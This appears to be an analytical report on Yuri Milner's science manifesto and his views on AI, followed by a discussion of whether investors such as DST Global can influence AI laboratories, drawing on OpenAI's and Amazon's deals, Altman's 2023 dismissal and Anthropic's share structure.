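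Milner finds the aim in the history of the universe, which he describes as a series of "phase transitions", or changes of state like water freezing into ice. Particles formed atoms, and some molecules began to copy themselves. The first cells reacted to their surroundings, which he counts as having a crude model of the world. Brains built better models, language let people share them, and science let people test them. Through humans, he writes, the universe is "waking up" and beginning to know itself. He concludes that the mission is "not invented but discovered, like a law of nature".

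This conclusion doesn't follow from the history. Milner worries that people will ignore his mission, which they couldn't do if it were a law of nature. Evolution also produced parasites and warfare, so singling out knowledge as the point of the story assumes that knowledge matters most. Someone could accept every scientific claim in the book and still think that reducing suffering was a better mission.

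Milner's practical arguments are stronger. He argues that even if the universe is bound to produce other minds, humans should pursue science because their survival depends on it. Promising scientific cultures in ancient Athens, China and the Islamic world faded, so modern science could stall too. A civilization without science could not deflect an asteroid or escape when the Sun grows too hot for life on Earth, in one to two billion years.

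He then considers whether humans are alone in the universe. If they are, their extinction might leave nobody to understand it for billions of years. If they aren't, other civilizations are probably much older and more advanced, and humans should make progress quickly in case they are hostile. Even friendly aliens might die out, so humans shouldn't rely on them to understand the universe. Milner therefore concludes that humans should explore in either case. His reasons support spending more on science, but they don't show that exploration should come before every other goal.

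The book ends with a five-point plan:

- spend more on fundamental science and space exploration;
- direct more AI research towards fundamental science;
- celebrate scientists as heroes;
- teach school subjects as parts of one history of the universe, and use art to tell it;
- build a culture that values knowledge and rational argument, in which everyone can take part.

The plan has no budget or timetable. Milner has paid for some of it himself, through the Breakthrough Prizes, which give scientists $3 million each at a televised ceremony, and through projects to search for extraterrestrial life and develop tiny interstellar probes.

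### Milner on artificial intelligence

Milner suggests that AI could be the next phase transition. Telescopes and computers helped people improve their models of the world, but AI might build new models itself, design experiments, and get better at both. He cites a survey in which AI researchers expected this to take about forty years on average, an estimate that now looks too long.

Milner recognizes that people might lose control of the process. He writes that machine learning is already partly a "black box" and that humans may one day be unable to understand an AI's answers or even its questions. He therefore wants people to steer AI towards the mission "now, while we still have control over it", and gives the technologists who build it a key role.

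But he does not treat losing the lead to machines as a disaster. His mission requires only that some kind of intelligence makes progress. He writes that if "silicon minds" make future discoveries, "our destiny will still be fulfilled". This is hard to reconcile with the rest of the book, which devotes many pages to keeping human civilization alive. Milner does not say that machines should replace people, and he imagines that humans and AI might explore together. Still, his mission could succeed without humans, because an AI might understand the universe very well and have no interest in human welfare.

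AI is also missing from the dangers he lists. The human-made threats are global war, bioterrorism and climate change, and those from space include asteroids, exploding stars and a hypothetical collapse of empty space. Milner does not discuss how developers could make an AI pursue the goal they intended, or what would happen if they failed. That is the central problem for people who worry about advanced AI, and SSI says it was founded to solve it.

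Milner does not say in the manifesto which AI companies he would fund. When he discussed it in March 2022, he talked about how the discovery of alien life might unite humanity. He does not appear to have made any prominent public statement about the risks of AI since then. The manifesto is therefore the best evidence of his views, but he published it three years before DST Global invested in SSI and may have changed his mind.

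## Whether such investors affect what AI laboratories do

Milner's beliefs and the identity of his investors matter for AI only if a late-stage investor can change what a laboratory does. Three plausible views differ mainly on where an investor's influence comes from.

### Little say, leverage or founder control

On one view, investors like DST Global have almost no influence over AI laboratories. They buy small stakes, take no board seats and sometimes sign away their voting rights. When investors offer a laboratory several times more money than it wants, as they did with OpenAI in August 2025, the laboratory can turn away anyone who makes demands. A fund that dislikes a laboratory's safety record can refuse to invest, but another fund will take its place at nearly the same price, so the refusal mainly changes who profits. DST Global also has a commercial reason to keep quiet, since it wins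 deals through its reputation for leaving founders alone.

Others think investors influence laboratories without voting. A laboratory may be able to replace any one fund, but it can't replace investors as a group, and together they determine which laboratories can afford to compete. They can attach conditions to their money. Even without conditions, a fund eventually needs to sell its stake, and growing revenue makes it easier to list or sell the company. Many investors also back several rivals at once. An investor with shares in SSI, Anthropic and Mistral gains most when the whole industry grows, but also loses less when one of the three slows down.

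An investor can also influence a company by giving its votes away. A shareholder who hands its votes to the founder removes a possible check on that founder, and once one investor offers such terms, others have to match them to get into good deals. One investor could change how a whole industry runs its companies this way without giving an order. Whether that makes AI more dangerous depends on what the shareholder would have used its votes for. Most shareholders want profit. Without their votes, a founder who cares more about safety than they do can act on that concern more easily, but a reckless founder is harder to stop.

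### Conditions on OpenAI's money

OpenAI's funding rounds suggest that large investors, at least, can set conditions that constrain an AI laboratory. According to press reports, investors in the October 2024 round could ask for their money back if OpenAI did not become a more conventional for-profit company within two years. SoftBank, the Japanese group that led the 2025 round, announced that its investment could fall from $40 billion to $20 billion if OpenAI had not restructured by the end of that year. OpenAI completed the restructuring that October.

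It is hard to tell how much of this the investors caused, because OpenAI's managers wanted the change too. Under the old structure, investors had agreed to cap their profits at up to 100 times their investment, according to the Harvard Law Review's *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, and the nonprofit's board controlled everything. Investors also did not get all they might have wanted, because OpenAI dropped its plan to end the nonprofit's control of the business after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware.

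Amazon's investment of February 2026 is easier to study, because Amazon had to publish part of the contract. It agreed to buy $15 billion of OpenAI shares by the end of March and committed to another $35 billion. Under Amazon's *Equity Commitment* (2026), the letter covering the $35 billion, Amazon could buy those shares at any time. It had to buy them if OpenAI prepared to go public or reached a milestone whose description the companies blacked out. Some commentators guessed that the milestone was artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across most kinds of work. GeekWire noted that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had seemed to rule this out.

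The two triggers obliged Amazon to pay. They gave OpenAI a reason to float on the stock market, since it could collect up to $35 billion by doing so, but nothing in the letter obliged it to float.

Amazon had more leverage through its cloud business. Its commitment would lapse if the two companies' collaboration agreement ended, so OpenAI could have lost $35 billion by ending it. In accompanying deals, OpenAI agreed to use two gigawatts of Amazon's Trainium chips, which would draw roughly the output of two large nuclear plants. It also added $100 billion over eight years to a $38 billion cloud contract. OpenAI (2026) announced that Amazon would be the only outside cloud company to distribute Frontier, its platform for running AI agents in businesses, and that the two would develop customized models for Amazon's own products. These terms affect which chips OpenAI uses, who sells its products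 and what some of its researchers work on.

Neither trigger occurred, but Amazon paid anyway. It invested $13.7 billion of the $35 billion in the second quarter and the other $21.3 billion soon afterwards, according to 钛媒体's *亚马逊完成对OpenAI总计500亿美元全额投资*. 张, in *500亿美元投资都完成，亚马逊持股OpenAI5%，此前已投Anthropic*, relayed a Financial Times report that Amazon agreed to pay in full only after OpenAI renegotiated its contract with Microsoft in April. The old contract had given Microsoft near-exclusive control over OpenAI's cloud services, so Amazon seems to have cared about whether it could sell OpenAI computing power. Lee (2026), in *Amazon deepens OpenAI ties with US$50B AWS expansion*, also described the investment as a way to trade capital for computing demand. Amazon had also committed up to $33 billion to Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival, and had already paid $18 billion of it.

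DST Global has no cloud business, so it cannot strike this kind of bargain. It is also too small to set many terms in a very large round. Investors in OpenAI's 2026 round signed a common purchase agreement, but Amazon also had private letters. A smaller investor benefits from conditions that the largest ones negotiate but seldom sets its own. DST Global would have had more room to bargain at SSI in 2024, when it was one of five investors.

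### The attempt to remove Sam Altman

In November 2023, OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed Altman and rehired him a few days later. Microsoft had invested $10 billion in OpenAI early that year, but it had no vote on the decision. It would also have struggled to challenge the board in court, because usually only a nonprofit's directors and the state attorney general can sue to enforce the directors' duties.

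OpenAI's employees forced the board to reverse its dismissal of Altman by threatening to resign together and join Microsoft. Most of the directors who had voted to dismiss him then left the board.

*Amoral Drift* uses this episode to revise a theory by the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales, who argued that public companies tend to abandon their social commitments because of how shareholders respond to takeover bids. If a bidder plans to raise profits by polluting more, each small shareholder knows that one vote will not change the outcome, so even those who dislike pollution sell. Boards know this, and pollute more themselves to keep such bidders away.

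According to *Amoral Drift*, AI companies guarded against their shareholders but overlooked "superstakeholders", meaning employees and suppliers who also own a share of future profits. Laboratories depend on scarce researchers and on computers owned by big technology companies, so these employees and suppliers can do more damage by leaving than most shareholders can by voting.

The episode is good evidence that an investor can have influence without votes, but weaker evidence that Microsoft's influence came from investing. Microsoft could hire OpenAI's staff, and it ran the computers they relied on. A supplier that owned no shares could have done the same. The employees' motives are uncertain too. They had money at stake, but they may also have been loyal to Altman or angry at a board that had explained itself poorly.

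DST Global could not have offered OpenAI's employees computers or several hundred research jobs, but it could add to the financial pressure by buying employees' shares, as it did at Facebook. When the board dismissed Altman, the investment firm Thrive Capital was preparing to buy shares from OpenAI's staff at a valuation of about $86 billion, according to press reports. Employees who are about to sell have a direct reason to oppose anything that lowers the price, including a costly decision made for safety. A fund that regularly buys from staff strengthens that incentive even if it asks for nothing. DST Global's known investments in SSI and Anthropic were in rounds that raised new money for the companies, so it would have this effect there only if it also buys shares from their employees.

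### Anthropic's defences against its investors

Anthropic has gone further than most companies to limit what investors can make it do. When it filed to go public in October 2026, it set out five classes of common stock, only one of them for sale, as Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, reported. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes them as follows:

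| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Share of profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, among others | One per share | Yes |
| N | Mainly strategic business partners | None, except where the law requires | Yes |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% on general matters | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects a majority of the board | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters only | No |

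Anthropic set up the trust to keep the company to its public purpose, which is to develop advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. The trustees have no financial interest in Anthropic. The founders' 50.1% lets them fill every board seat that the trust does not, even if every other shareholder votes against them.

Investors used to have slightly more power. When *Amoral Drift* described the company, before the filing, preferred shareholders could elect one of its five directors.

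DST Global probably has, or will have, Class A shares, since it is a financial investor and Class N is mainly for business partners. If it invested $1 billion in May 2026, it would have roughly 0.05% of the general votes, which may be too few to change anything. A company that supplies Anthropic's computers may have considerable influence even if it has no votes.

The structure gives less protection against people inside the company. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, points out that the founders and employees can together overrule the trust. Both groups own shares whose value depends on Anthropic's success, so they are the superstakeholders that *Amoral Drift* warns about. There is also a gap in who can hold the trustees to account. According to Anthropic's legal advisers, the company can sue them, and so can groups of shareholders who have owned enough stock for long enough.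 Shareholders might well sue trustees who cost them money, but they have little reason to sue those who allow something profitable and unsafe.

Some lawyers worry instead that investors have too little control. Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry’s Risk*, compare OpenAI and Anthropic with the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's when Unilever owned it. According to Governance Intelligence's *OpenAI, Anthropic and the governance risks of ‘self-appointed mission guardians’* (2026), they argue that all three let investors supply the money without giving them final authority over how managers balance profit against a social mission. This is a risk for anyone buying the shares, but people outside the company might welcome it if those with final authority use it well.

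Anthropic's training delay was a small test of these defences. On 30 November 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. He had called for a slowdown in AI development in September (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's explanation that Anthropic wanted better security and alignment first and that no incident had prompted the decision. Amodei called the delay "very substantial" because leading American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart.

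Anthropic's shares rose on the news of the pause, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026). If investors controlled the pace of the company's work, one would expect them to have prevented the pause. That they didn't is mildly reassuring, but outsiders don't know whether any investor objected, so the founders may have had nobody to overrule. Anthropic could also easily afford to wait. Mowshowitz calculated from the October filing that it had $131 billion on hand out of $141 billion raised.

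A longer delay at a company short of cash would be a much harder test, and Anthropic could one day face it. Mowshowitz put its commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion, about six times its cash. It will have to pay the rest from revenue or raise more money. If it needs new investors, it will have to consider what they want, whoever has the votes. This is the best argument that money matters more than votes, but it applies far more to investors as a group than to DST Global alone.

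### The bargain with founders

Some legal scholarship supports the idea that founder-friendly investors make companies more reckless. Broughman and Wansley (2023), in *Risk-Seeking Governance*, start from the fact that venture capitalists spread their money over many companies, while a founder's wealth is mostly in one. A founder might have a choice between selling a company for $100 million and taking a gamble with a 10% chance of making it worth $2 billion and a 90% chance of making it worthless. The gamble is worth $200 million on average, so an investor with fifty such companies would want the founder to take it, but a sensible founder might prefer the certain money.

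Broughman and Wansley argue that investors resolve this conflict through an unspoken bargain. The founder takes the gamble, and in return the investor lets the founder sell some shares early, offers job security when the company struggles and arranges a soft landing if it fails. Investors with a reputation for treating founders well can invest on better terms, but they supervise less and so suffer more when a company goes wrong. People who never agreed to the bargain also bear some of the risk, without being paid for it.

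The two scholars explained on the CLS Blue Sky Blog (2023) that founders may want this deal even when closer supervision would make the company more valuable. They also think the courts of Delaware, where many American companies incorporate, can do little about it. *Why have venture capitalists become so founder-friendly?* (2024), a summary from Vanderbilt University, adds that the harm to society could be great if people rely on investors to monitor private companies in lightly regulated industries. The scholars doubt any simple policy would fix this.

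More recent research points to the same conclusion, though it is not about AI. Epstein's *Shining a Light on Founder Fraud and VC Litigation* reviews two papers on fraud and litigation at venture-backed companies, and lists founder-friendly structures among the conditions that can lead to lawsuits.

DST Global fits much of this description, since it promises founders money and freedom and supervises them little. But the theory fits AI laboratories less well. It assumes that founders are cautious and need to be rewarded for taking risks, whereas SSI's founders set out to build superintelligence before they had any investors. The risks in the theory are also financial. A laboratory could be financially healthy and still release a dangerous system, and attentive investors on its board might not object.

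At Anthropic, DST Global's restraint probably makes no difference, because the founders and the trust would outvote it. That restraint could matter more at SSI, where DST Global may own a few per cent and the founders' voting power is unknown. If DST Global gave the founders its votes, that could be good for safety, because investors' most likely complaint about SSI is that it has nothing to sell.

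### Whether DST Global has pressed a laboratory

Globes reported, without citing a source, that Milner wanted faster progress at SSI, which is the closest thing to a reported case of DST Global pressing a laboratory on strategy. Sutskever could have ignored any such request, and the article did not describe Milner as pressing SSI on safety. Private conversations between investors and founders rarely become public, so a lack of documented cases would not show that Milner doesn't share his opinions with founders.

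Most of the documents that could settle this question are private. SSI's certificate of incorporation should show how many votes each class of shares carries, and its shareholder agreements would show whether DST Global has signed a voting proxy, can veto a sale or receives regular information about the company. Side letters can also give an investor rights that other shareholders lack.

Anthropic's public prospectus sets out what shareholders can do in its sections on governance and share capital. DST Global's stake is probably too small for the list of owners with more than 5%, but it could appear among the shareholders selling in the offering. For OpenAI, the most useful document would be the "Investment Letter" that Amazon signed alongside its commitment, but neither company has published the letter. Amazon was obliged to pay the $35 billion only after OpenAI had kept the promises it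 made to Amazon in that letter.
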